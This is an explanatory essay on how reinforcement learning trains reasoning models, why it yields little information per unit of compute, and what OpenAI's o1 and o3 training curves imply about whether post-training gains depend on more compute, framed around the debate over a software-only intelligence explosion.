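# The compute cost of reinforcement learning, and whether post-training gains are really compute gains

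## How reasoning models are trained, and the argument about compute

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, often at length, before it answers. OpenAI announced the first widely known one, o1, in September 2024, and in early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it had trained a similar model, R1. Both companies took an ordinary language model and trained it further by reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts a task repeatedly, each attempt gets a score, and the training process adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Much of the progress in language models since then has come from this kind of training.

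Reinforcement learning uses a lot of computation for each piece of feedback, since the model may have to write thousands of words of reasoning before it gets a score. Some analysts conclude that recent progress owes more to increased computing power than to better ideas, and that it would slow if the supply of chips stopped growing. This bears on the larger dispute over whether AI systems that do AI research could set off a runaway acceleration using only existing chips.

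### From predicting text to solving problems

How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5? There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5. Six numbers (15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90) are multiples of both, so the answer is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47.

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word, in a large body of text. Suppose that text includes a textbook page that works through this problem. When the model reaches "33 + 20 − 6 =", it assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The training program compares this prediction with the actual next token, "47", and slightly changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make "47" more probable. It does the same for every other token in the text. The result is a base model, which has learned a good deal of mathematics but only continues text.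 Given just the question, it might answer it or write another exam question, because in exam papers one question often follows another.

Post-training is all the training that comes afterwards. One part is fine-tuning on examples, in which people write good answers to questions and the model learns to imitate them, again token by token. Another part is reinforcement learning, which scores answers the model itself produces, so it doesn't need example answers to imitate. For reasoning models, the score is usually a verifiable reward, meaning one that a program can compute. For the counting problem, the program only has to check whether the final number is 47.

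Now let the model attempt the problem eight times. Each complete attempt, with all its working, is a rollout. The rollouts differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. One counts the two sets of multiples, subtracts the overlap and gets 47. Another forgets the overlap and gets 53. A third makes two mistakes that happen to cancel and also arrives at 47. Say that three of the eight end in 47 and score 1, while the other five score 0. The average score is then 0.375. In a common version of the method, the training program subtracts this average from each score, which leaves +0.625 for each success and −0.375 for each failure, and changes the parameters in the direction

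$$\sum_{i=1}^{8} (R_i - \bar{R})\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_i),$$

where $y_i$ is the text of rollout $i$, $R_i$ its score, $\bar{R}$ the average score and $p_\theta(y_i)$ the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ writes that text. In words, every token in a successful rollout becomes somewhat more likely and every token in a failed one somewhat less. If all eight rollouts succeed, or all eight fail, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

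A rollout that reaches the right answer through mistakes that cancel out gets as much credit as one with sound reasoning. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, points out that DeepSeek trained R1 this way, rewarding correct answers but not correct intermediate steps. The method still works because, over many thousands of problems, sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does, so it receives more credit overall. R1 also learned to write longer chains of reasoning without being shown how.

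Programming tasks work the same way on a larger scale. During the rollout, the model uses tools to open files, edit code and run it, and the reward depends on whether the finished program passes its tests. The method is harder to apply when checking is slow or a matter of taste. Epoch AI's examples are a robot arm, which can take minutes to make a single attempt, and video editing, where someone has to judge whether each cut is good.

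### Where the compute goes

Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are elementary calculations such as multiplications. A developer uses compute on a model at three stages.

A developer uses pretraining compute once per base model, to process the text and update the parameters. RL compute is used to generate rollouts and update the model based on them. This is also done once, though a developer can add more by training for longer. A finished model uses inference compute every time somebody runs it, and the amount grows with the number of tokens it produces. If a model produces 3,000 tokens on the counting problem where an older one produced 100, each answer takes roughly thirty times as much compute.

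Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), sharply distinguishes RL compute from inference compute because their economics differ. A company can spread the cost of training over all its customers, so the training cost per answer falls as it gains customers, but longer answers raise the cost of serving every customer each time.

Training compute and inference compute are hard to separate in practice. Generating a rollout is the same operation as answering a user, and is counted as training only because of its purpose. More importantly, reinforcement learning teaches a model to make good use of long chains of reasoning, which require more compute each time the model is used. When a reasoning model beats its base model, some of the improvement may come from better reasoning at a given length and some from the greater length. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly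 from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord tries to separate these effects by comparing the two models when both use the same number of tokens.

None of this includes the compute used to find out what works. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other runs outside the final training of its released models. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips has to divide their time between these experiments, training models and running them for users.

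### Software progress and the fixed stock of chips

The alternative to more compute is better software. Epoch AI defines software progress in training as a fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, whether the cause is a better algorithm or better data. The size of the fall leads to a convenient measure:

effective compute = actual training compute × efficiency gain from software.

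If a new technique lets a developer reach the same result with a third of the compute, its compute-equivalent gain is three, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP achieves what previously took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Multiplying compute by the gain in this way treats the two as independent, but they may not be. Some techniques, called scale-dependent improvements, help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones, so their gain stops growing when a developer stops adding compute.

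Reinforcement learning for reasoning is hard to classify as either software progress or added compute. The recipe was a discovery, and Epoch AI counts the first reasoning models as software progress, but running the same recipe with ten times as many rollouts only adds compute. Comparing a model from early 2024 with one from 2026 shows the combined effect of the recipe, the extra rollouts and the longer answers.

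The distinction matters most for the idea of an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) recounts that the mathematician I. J. Good introduced the term in 1965, reasoning that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the modern version as a loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again. In a software-only intelligence explosion, the loop runs on improvements in software while the stock of chips stays fixed. Whether that is possible matters mainly for speed, because new chips require factories and data centres that take years to build, whereas a laboratory can use an improved model to develop the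 next one almost at once. It also matters for policy. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) observes that most proposals for governing AI rely on tracking and regulating computer hardware, and such rules would be much less effective if capability could rise rapidly on hardware that a company already owned. Nobody expects chip production to stop, but the fixed stock is a useful test case because, if progress could accelerate even then, a shortage of chips would not be a safeguard.

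### The argument

The sceptical argument about reinforcement learning has four premises.

1. Reinforcement learning buys less capability per unit of compute than pretraining did.
2. The gains from post-training since late 2024 came mostly from more compute, either in training or in use.
3. With compute fixed, such gains would therefore be slow.
4. A software-only intelligence explosion needs fast gains at fixed compute.

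If all four premises hold, the case for a software-only explosion weakens. Ord argues for the first premise and for the part of the second about use. Epoch AI argues that an explosion is less likely if progress depends on growing compute.

The conclusion is that the case is weaker, not that the outcome is impossible, because the case relies on extrapolation. Nobody has observed fully automated AI research, so forecasters estimate how much software improved in the past as research effort grew, then apply that ratio to a future in which AI systems supply the effort. But compute was also growing quickly during that period. Chan and colleagues warn that if some of the measured software improvement was really the effect of more chips, forecasters have credited researchers with too much, and their forecasts for a world with fixed compute are too high.

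The second premise does not follow from the first. A method can respond poorly to compute and still deliver large gains for little additional compute, provided that it starts from a small enough amount. Suppose a developer has used 100 units of compute on pretraining and 1 unit on reinforcement learning. Raising the RL compute tenfold takes 9 more units, bringing the total from 101 to 110. Raising pretraining tenfold would take 900 more. Even if the tenfold increase in RL brought only half the improvement of the tenfold increase in pretraining, it would require a hundredth of the additional compute. Ord uses much the same arithmetic to explain why early RL training was worthwhile despite scaling badly. This advantage ends as RL compute catches up with pretraining. Once a developer uses 100 units on each, another tenfold increase in RL takes the total from 200 to 1,100, or 5.5 times as much.

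The phrase "less capability per unit of compute" can mislead, because Ord's claim is about proportional increases. It says that each tenfold increase in RL compute adds less capability than a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would. The first few units of RL compute may well have added more capability than the same amount would have added to an already enormous pretraining run. If so, the early gains look like the result of discovering a new and underused place to spend compute, and the second premise would be doubtful for training. It could still be true of use, since a developer who adds 10% to its training bill may also be selling answers that take thirty times as many tokens.

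The third premise also has a gap, because a fixed stock of chips does not mean a fixed amount of RL compute. The developer who uses 1 unit of a 101-unit budget for RL can raise that tenfold by moving 9 units from elsewhere. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* applies the same logic to a growing budget, where RL compute can grow faster than total training compute only until it makes up most of the total. After that, a developer with fixed chips who wants ten times as much RL compute has to wait about ten times as long for it, so gains would be slow. But this assumes that the training recipe stays the same, and automated researchers might find ways to get more learning from each rollout or to write better training problems. Epoch AI itself raises the possibility that better RL environments, meaning the tasks and the programs that score them, could be enough to drive an explosion.

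The fourth premise is close to true by definition, so hardly anyone would dispute it, but "fast" can mean different things. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets the threshold at a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in under a year without more hardware. Chan and colleagues require only that years of progress fit into months or less. The fast gains also don't have to come from reinforcement learning. If software improvements halve the compute needed to run a model, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers without anyone training a smarter model.

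The Forethought essay on bottlenecks tries to answer an older objection that also appeals to compute. According to this objection, research stalls because researchers, human or artificial, need chips to test their ideas, so a million brilliant systems would all be waiting for the same chips. The argument about reinforcement learning would apply even if experiments needed no compute, because it concerns a shortage of compute for training and running the improved model, after somebody has had the idea and shown that it works.

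## Why reinforcement learning gets less information from each unit of compute

Pretraining gives a model the right answer at every token, while reinforcement learning gives it one score for a whole rollout. The claim that reinforcement learning produces less capability per unit of compute than pretraining starts from this difference. Toby Ord and others have used it to estimate how much compute each method needs to obtain one bit of information.

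### One training step

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company, which makes an AI code editor, trained a model to do programming work, using the same basic method as in the counting problem. The model makes a group of attempts at each task, and each attempt earns a reward for the correctness and quality of the resulting code. The training program then computes the rollout's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average:

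$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j,$$

where $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group. In the counting problem, these were the values +0.625 and −0.375. As there, the program uses the advantages to update the model's weights.

The formula comes from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method DeepSeek used for R1. The original version of GRPO also divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Cursor dropped this step because dividing by a tiny standard deviation turns trivial differences into large advantages when every attempt is equally correct.

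The advantage has a single value for the whole rollout, so every token in it gets the same credit or blame. Composer 2 sometimes summarises its progress when a task becomes too long for its context window, and Cursor applies the final reward to those summaries too.

### Bits per FLOP

If a model passes a task with probability $p$, finding out whether it passed conveys on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

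bits of information. This is 1 bit at a pass rate of 50%, but only about 0.08 bits at 1% or 99%, where the result is rarely a surprise. The eight attempts at the counting problem, three of them successful, yield at most 8 × H(0.375) ≈ 7.6 bits between them, however long they are.

Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay by Ord, estimates the corresponding figure for pretraining. A model can learn at most about 16 bits from each token, the amount needed to pick one token out of a vocabulary of 100,000. But a lot of text is predictable, and Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining.

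The compute needed per token depends on $N$, the number of active parameters, which are the parameters the model uses for a given token. Processing a token takes about $2N$ FLOP, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training also requires working backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about $4N$ more. Pretraining therefore takes about $6N$ FLOP per token, or $2N$ per bit.

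In reinforcement learning, the model first generates each token for 2N FLOP and then trains on it for 6N. A rollout of 10,000 tokens costs 80,000N FLOP and, at a pass rate of 50%, yields at most one bit. That makes a bit 40,000 times as expensive as in pretraining. The same calculation for other rollout lengths and pass rates gives these multiples:

| Tokens per rollout | 50% pass rate | 1% or 99% pass rate |
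|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 50,000 |
| 10,000 | 40,000 | 500,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 4 million | 50 million |

Ord gets a range of 1,000 to 1,000,000 with a simpler method that doesn't count generation separately. The upper end relies on a guess about long tasks. METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, let OpenAI's o3 use about 16 million tokens per task, counting both input and output. Ord supposes that about 1 million of these would be output.

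Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, argued in late 2025 that the comparison is even worse for most of training. In *bits per sample*, Patel splits the quantity into two factors:

bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample.

Long rollouts reduce the first factor and low pass rates reduce the second. Suppose an untrained model has to continue "The sky is". In pretraining, the training text supplies the next word, "blue". In reinforcement learning, the model might output "halcyon", receive only the signal that this is wrong, and need something like 100,000 guesses to produce "blue". Patel adds that each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes roughly the same amount of compute. Going from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 takes four of these improvements, and nearly every rollout during that time fails.

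Averaged over all cases, seeing the right answer conveys at least as much information as finding out whether one guess was right. Patel's formulas seem to show reinforcement learning yielding more bits than pretraining once the pass rate exceeds 50%, but only because the pretraining formula, $-\log p$, leaves out the more surprising cases, where the token the model expected turns out to be wrong.

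Low pass rates are especially wasteful because they often produce groups of rollouts with identical scores, from which the model learns nothing. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem and makes eight attempts, all eight fail 92% of the time. At a pass rate of 50%, all eight attempts get the same score less than 1% of the time.

Developers therefore try to keep problems at the right difficulty. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, published in May 2026, reports that the model began to solve most of its training problems during reinforcement learning, so the company selected and created harder ones as the run went on. Harder problems don't help a developer who wants to make a model more reliable at things it already does well. As Ord points out, raising a success rate above 99% may mean training on tasks that the model nearly always passes.

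### Idle chips

FLOP counts understate the chip time that reinforcement learning takes, because chips spend much of a rollout waiting for data from memory. To generate a token, a chip has to load the model's weights, which takes longer than the arithmetic, and it can't start on the next token of the same rollout until it has finished this one. Running many rollouts at once reduces the waiting, because each load serves all of them. In pretraining the whole text already exists, so a chip can process its tokens in parallel, and the arithmetic limits the speed.

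Sharing the load works less well as rollouts finish and fewer remain. *RollPacker* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 32 chips and found that the longest responses were 25 to 32 times the typical length. The update couldn't begin until the last response was complete, so chips that had finished their share stood idle. On mathematics problems, generation took 72% of the time and the updates took 23%, even though generation is only a quarter of the arithmetic (2N of the 8N FLOP per token). If the update phase uses chips about as well as pretraining does, generating a token and training on it takes more than four times as much chip time as pretraining on a token, but only 1.3 times as many FLOP.

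Longer responses make this worse. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026) found that generation took 64% to 82% of the time per step, and that this share rose with the maximum response length. *BubbleSpec* (2026) reported that chips could be idle or poorly used for more than 60% of rollout time when responses were long.

Better scheduling can recover a lot of this. Gao and colleagues postponed the problems that produced very long responses and ran them together, which by itself made training about 1.5 times as fast as on veRL, a widely used system. With further changes to how the chips divided the work, their complete system was 2 to 2.6 times as fast. *TIDE* (Jacob, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that idle and half-empty chips wasted 17% to 40% of chip time. Letting chips that had finished generating start computing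 the update gave a speed-up of up to 1.36 times. Asynchronous systems, including Cursor's, generate new rollouts while updates are under way. A developer with a fixed stock of chips could use all of these software improvements. But they save a factor of a few at most, which is small compared with the 40,000-fold gap in compute per bit.

### Credit assignment

Even when a rollout yields a full bit, that bit doesn't show which tokens were responsible for the outcome. Identifying them is called credit assignment. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on the subject and argues that the move from mathematics problems to agents has made it much harder. A solution to a hard competition problem may run to 10,000 to 30,000 tokens. An agent working on a software project takes between ten and more than a hundred turns, each with a response from the model and a result from its environment,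 and the total is often 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more. If the whole rollout gets a single advantage, a wrong action at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of sensible actions after it.

Averaging over many rollouts can separate good actions from bad ones, since good actions turn up more often in successes. But in longer rollouts, more other actions affect the result, so the averaging takes more rollouts. Using a rough scaling argument rather than a measurement, Zhang estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio for a single action is about 100 times worse in a 100-turn task than in a one-turn task. Zhang also cites experiments in which agents trained with one score per rollout fell into repetitive behaviour, because the signal was too noisy to distinguish useful actions from redundant ones.

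In an example from Cursor, the model calls a tool that doesn't exist partway through a task, gets the error "Tool not found", and then makes hundreds of valid calls. The one error has almost no effect on the final reward, so training does little to discourage it.

A developer can use extra compute to assign credit more precisely. VinePPO, one of the methods in Zhang's survey, has the model finish the problem several times from intermediate points in a rollout. The share of successes from each point shows how promising it was, but the model has to generate all the extra continuations. Other methods need less compute. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a score for the whole rollout with noisier comparisons between individual steps. It weights the two at each step by how improbable the model's own response was, which is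 already known from generating the rollout. On two agent benchmarks, this gave higher average success rates than the methods it was compared with, using almost no extra compute.

### Whether few bits mean little learning

Bits measure how surprising information is, and surprising information can be useless. Patel gives the example of a web page that begins "Bob's favorite color is". The model doesn't already know the next word, but learning it doesn't help with anything else. By contrast, a score for the model's own attempt at a programming task gives information about exactly the skill the developer wants to improve. Ord accepts this point, and also warns that the bit counts are upper limits on what a model could learn, which it may not reach under either method.

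In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested how small a useful change to a model can be. They froze a model with about 7 billion parameters and trained only 13 new numbers, which adjusted its weights along fixed directions. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91%. Fine-tuning on worked solutions, also with 13 numbers, reached 83%. The information needed to turn the old model into the new one fits in these 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits.

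Morris and colleagues suggest that worked solutions contain more information than rewards but don't show which parts matter, so the model has to learn the incidental wording along with the method. A reward is sparse but relates directly to success. The model came from the Qwen family, whose pretraining data may have included similar problems, and the small update probably made it better at using skills it already had. The result therefore doesn't show that 208 bits can teach mathematics to a model with no prior training in it.

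*LoRA Without Regret*, by Thinking Machines, a company that builds tools for training models, also supports the idea that models absorb little information from reinforcement learning. One of its runs used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. Each attempt supplies at most one bit, so the run could supply at most 320,000. Training a small add-on of 3 million parameters worked as well as training all 8 billion of the model's parameters. By the same count, DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, learned at most 5.3 million bits from 5.3 million attempts. Ord's calculations are therefore plausible estimates of how much information a model takes in, but they are a poor guide to how much it improves.

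*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post that describes itself as speculative, proposes that pretraining brings a model close to many skills, so that making it good at one of them takes only a small, precise change. Reinforcement learning can supply such a change quickly, sometimes producing strong gains in as few as ten steps, but it could never supply the huge number of bits needed to learn a language from scratch. As support, the post notes that fine-tuning a model on its own successful rollouts works worse than reinforcement learning in practice, even though it provides a target at every token and should win easily by the bit count. This is presumably because most of those targets concern wording that had nothing to do with the success.

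Ord guesses that reinforcement learning's gains will be narrow because it gets less information from each unit of compute than pretraining does. Pretraining on the whole internet improved models at thousands of tasks that nobody had specifically targeted, while reinforcement learning may mainly improve the tasks it trains on. If so, its early successes in mathematics and programming don't show that it will bring broad gains, because a developer who wanted equally large gains in many other fields might need separate training compute for each.

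Getting fewer bits from each unit of compute doesn't by itself mean that reinforcement learning scales badly. If it needed 40,000 times as much compute per bit as pretraining at every stage of training, each tenfold increase in compute could still bring as much improvement as it does in pretraining. The increases would bring less improvement only if information per FLOP fell faster during reinforcement learning than during pretraining. Information per FLOP falls when a developer moves on to tasks with longer rollouts, or when the model starts to pass nearly everything. But it rises when the pass rate on hard problems climbs from 1% towards 50%. The theory doesn't determine which effect is larger, so the rate of improvement with compute has to be measured from training curves.

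### Denser feedback

The limit of one bit per rollout applies only when the feedback is a single right-or-wrong score. Many tasks provide more detailed feedback. For example, when a program fails, the error message often shows where the failure occurred.

Cursor used this kind of information to train Composer 2.5, in a method it calls targeted textual feedback. For the call to the nonexistent tool, the training program goes back to that turn and inserts a hint, such as a reminder of which tools are available. With the hint, the same model gives the wrong tool a lower probability and a valid one a higher probability. The program then adjusts the model so that its probabilities without the hint move towards those it had with the hint. It makes this adjustment for that turn only, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning on the whole rollout. Cursor applied the method to various habits, from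 coding style to the way the model communicates, but published no comparison with a model trained without it.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, did measure the effect of a similar method. After a failed attempt, they show the model the feedback, such as a runtime error, and have it reassess every token it wrote. The advantage of a token becomes

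$$A_{i,t} = \log \frac{p_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, f_i, y_{i,<t})}{p_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})},$$

where $x$ is the problem, $f_i$ the feedback on attempt $i$, and $y_{i,<t}$ the text before token $t$. A token gets a positive advantage if the feedback makes it look like a better choice, and a negative one if it makes it look worse. The model doesn't have to generate anything new, so the extra cost is small.

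On competitive programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 48.8% accuracy with this method and 41.2% with an improved version of GRPO. The method matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated attempts. But in a related version of the experiment, where correct solutions replaced error messages, GRPO was ahead on biology questions after five hours of training.

On-policy distillation gets feedback on every token from a stronger model. The weaker model, the student, writes a rollout, and the stronger model, the teacher, calculates the probability that it would have written each token itself. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares reinforcement learning to learning chess by finding out only who won each game, and on-policy distillation to having a coach grade every move. It cites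 results from the Qwen team, who raised a model's score on a mathematics competition to 67.6% with 17,920 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, and to 74.4% when they instead used 1,800 GPU-hours of on-policy distillation.

Thinking Machines also ran an experiment that isolates the effect of denser feedback more cleanly. It trained a base model by reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then distilled the trained model into a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than 10 steps. Distillation also worked with shorter rollouts and fewer of them per step, so overall it used 50 to 100 times less compute than reinforcement learning.

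That is a large saving, but it is much smaller than the difference in feedback. Grading every token in a rollout of several thousand tokens gives thousands of times as much feedback as a single score. If learning were proportional to bits of feedback, distillation should have reduced compute by a factor of thousands.

The saving also leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Thinking Machines describes reinforcement learning as mostly a search for good strategies, which distillation can copy with little compute once they have been found. *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes using sparse rewards for models capable of discovering better behaviour, and dense feedback to pass that behaviour on to smaller models. A company with the world's strongest model has no better teacher to copy, so distillation can't replace its search, though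 it can produce smaller models that take less compute to run. The methods of Cursor and of Hübotter and colleagues don't need a stronger teacher, because the model teaches itself with the help of extra information. If they work as well on the largest models as on small ones, they would reduce the compute needed for the search itself.

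## What the laboratories' own curves show

Companies usually keep the training curves of their best models secret, but OpenAI published one when it announced o1 and another when it launched o3. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025, revised November 2025), Ord used these curves to estimate how quickly scores rise with RL compute.

### The o1 and o3 charts

OpenAI announced o1 with two graphs of the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. In one graph the score rises with RL compute, and in the other with the inference compute the finished model uses to answer. Both compute axes are logarithmic, so each equal step multiplies compute by the same factor, and each axis covers about a hundredfold increase.

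The score rose from about 20% to about 80% with 100 times more inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times more RL compute. That is 30 percentage points per tenfold increase in inference compute and 16.5 per tenfold increase in RL compute. Ord reasons that RL therefore needs about twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain, so going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times more RL compute.

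Percentage points aren't an ideal measure, because a score can't exceed 100% and gains usually shrink as it gets close. The two lines also cover different ranges. Log-odds allow for this. The log-odds of a score $p$ are

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is 0 at 50%, about 1.4 at 80% and about 2.9 at 95%. On this scale the hundredfold increase in RL compute brings a gain of about 1.4, and the hundredfold increase in inference compute a gain of about 2.8. The ratio is still two to one.

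The o3 graph uses another version of AIME. The score rises from about 26% to 88% as training compute increases 1,000-fold for o1 and another tenfold for o3. The table shows how much each graph implies RL compute must increase to raise the score from 20% to 80%, depending on the scale on which the trend is assumed to be a straight line.

| Graph | Scale | Gain per tenfold increase in RL | RL increase needed for 20% to 80% |
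|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | percentage points | 16.5 | 4,300 times |
| o1 | log-odds | 0.69 | 11,000 times |
| o3 | percentage points | 15.5 | 7,400 times |
| o3 | log-odds | 0.76 | 4,500 times |

Ord's figure of 10,000 is near the top of this range, but even the lowest figure is far above the hundredfold increase that inference needs.

OpenAI's presenters didn't explain what the compute axis of the o3 graph measures. Epoch AI concluded that it is almost certainly RL compute. The earliest version of o1 on the graph has a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scores about 25%, which would be very unlikely if the axis included pretraining.

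If RL compute must grow by twice as many orders of magnitude as inference compute to produce the same gain, the factor for RL is the square of the factor for inference. Multiplying RL compute by 10 then helps about as much as tripling inference compute, since the square root of 10 is about 3.2.

Ord checks this rule against OpenAI's graphs of score against tokens used. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL compute as o1, and o3 reaches the same scores as o1 with about a third of the tokens, as the rule predicts. GPT-5 needs about a third as many tokens as o3 on a software benchmark and a science benchmark. This would also fit the rule if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL compute as o3, but Ord has no independent figure for GPT-5's RL compute, so the comparison adds little support for the rule.

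Even the comparison of o1 with o3 isolates the effect of RL only if both started from the same base model. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o. Vladimir Nesov, in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), thought it very likely that o3 had a newer base model than o1. If Nesov is right, some of the improvement came from pretraining, and the tenfold increase in RL contributed less than Ord supposes.

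DeepSeek has also published curves, and Epoch AI notes that R1's accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) breaks down R1-Zero's results on a set of mathematics problems by difficulty. On the three easiest levels, accuracy quickly reached 90% to 95% and stayed there, while on the hardest it climbed from about 55% to 90%. A curve for a whole benchmark averages results on problems the model has already mastered and problems it is still learning, so its slope depends partly on the proportion of each.

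### Objections to the slope

In reply to Ord, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) objects that OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, that the slopes rest on only a few points, and that such trends often depend on details outsiders can't see.

The missing numbers matter least, because comparing the slopes requires only relative amounts of compute. Ord's revised version reproduces a copy of the o1 chart on which OpenAI labelled those relative amounts, and the labels confirm that both axes cover a hundredfold increase. The absolute amounts are still secret.

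The small number of points is a bigger problem, because a modest error in the slope becomes a large error in the compute estimate. If the true RL line on the o1 chart ran from 30% to 69% instead of from 33% to 66%, going from 20% to 80% would take about 1,200 times more RL compute instead of 4,300. If the line ran from 36% to 63%, it would take 28,000 times more. Ord's evidence shows that RL had the shallower slope in these runs, but it doesn't determine the size of the penalty to within a factor of ten.

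Epoch AI also argues that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient at that stage. If RL compute is 1% of pretraining compute, halving it reduces total training compute by only about half a percent. OpenAI's researchers could achieve more by getting RL to work on new kinds of tasks. Epoch AI thinks RL has probably become considerably more efficient since then, largely through better and more varied training tasks.

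A more efficient recipe can leave the slope unchanged, though, as it would if it halved the compute needed to reach every score. It has to make the curve steeper to overturn Ord's estimate. Epoch AI cites one example, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), whose recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO in much smaller runs. Doubling the RL slope on the o1 chart would remove the gap between RL and inference.

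Longer rollouts could explain some of the shallow slope. R1's rollouts grew longer during training, and o1's may have too. If rollout length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many steps. If scores rise with the logarithm of the number of steps, each tenfold increase in compute then brings half the gain it would with rollouts of constant length. A developer could avoid part of this loss by training the model to reason more concisely.

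The exchange rate between RL and inference applies only to tasks a model could already do with enough inference. For those tasks, Epoch AI agrees with Ord that more inference is often the more efficient choice. But RL also enables models to do tasks that they couldn't do before with any amount of inference, including many of the long software tasks METR uses. Epoch AI accepts that models typically need long outputs for these tasks, so users still pay for more inference, although the price of any given capability falls quickly.

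### The millionfold estimate

OpenAI used about 100 times more pretraining compute for each new generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4. Ord estimates that a gain as large as one of those generations would take about a million times more RL compute.

The o1 and o3 charts can't answer this alone, because they compare RL with inference, not with pretraining. The estimate needs an additional assumption about how much inference is worth a given amount of pretraining. Ord takes it from work by Andy Jones in 2021 and by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI in 2023, who estimated that 1,000 times more inference compute achieves about as much as 100 times more training compute. By the square rule, matching 1,000 times more inference takes 1,000,000 times more RL:

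$$100\times\text{ pretraining} \;\approx\; 1{,}000\times\text{ inference} \;\approx\; 1{,}000{,}000\times\text{ RL}.$$

Ord calls this an educated guess, and the step from pretraining to inference is its weakest part. Jones studied programs that play board games, and both estimates are older than reasoning models, which RL trains specifically to make good use of long answers. If 100 times more inference were enough to match 100 times more pretraining, the factor for RL would be 10,000 instead of a million. The estimate also extends the RL trend over six orders of magnitude, but the longest published curve covers four.

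According to the full chain, the required increase in RL compute is the cube of the equivalent increase in pretraining compute, so tripling RL compute would be worth only a 1.4-fold increase in pretraining compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues instead that, after the breakthrough of September 2024, tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Epoch AI warns that its underlying numbers come from limited data and vary between benchmarks.

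Epoch AI and Ord may disagree partly because they are measuring different things. Epoch AI is considering useful tasks such as coding and search, which post-training can target directly, while Ord is asking about the kind of general improvement that people noticed between GPT-3 and GPT-4. But the o1 and o3 charts also measure a skill that RL targets directly, competition mathematics, so if anything they should show larger gains from RL than a test of general ability would.

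### Why the early gains were nearly free

How long a method with a shallow slope remains a bargain depends on its share of the budget. If RL compute is $s$ times pretraining compute, increasing it tenfold multiplies the total by

$$\frac{1+10s}{1+s}.$$

| RL compute before | RL compute after | Increase in total training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of pretraining | 10% of pretraining | 1.09 times |
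| 10% of pretraining | equal to pretraining | 1.8 times |
| equal to pretraining | 10 times pretraining | 5.5 times |
| 10 times pretraining | 100 times pretraining | 9.2 times |

Ord uses the top row to illustrate the step from o1 to o3. If total training compute rose from 1.01 to 1.1 times pretraining compute, OpenAI used about 9% more training compute to get the same improvement as tripling the tokens per answer. Using longer answers instead would have tripled the compute needed to serve every user.

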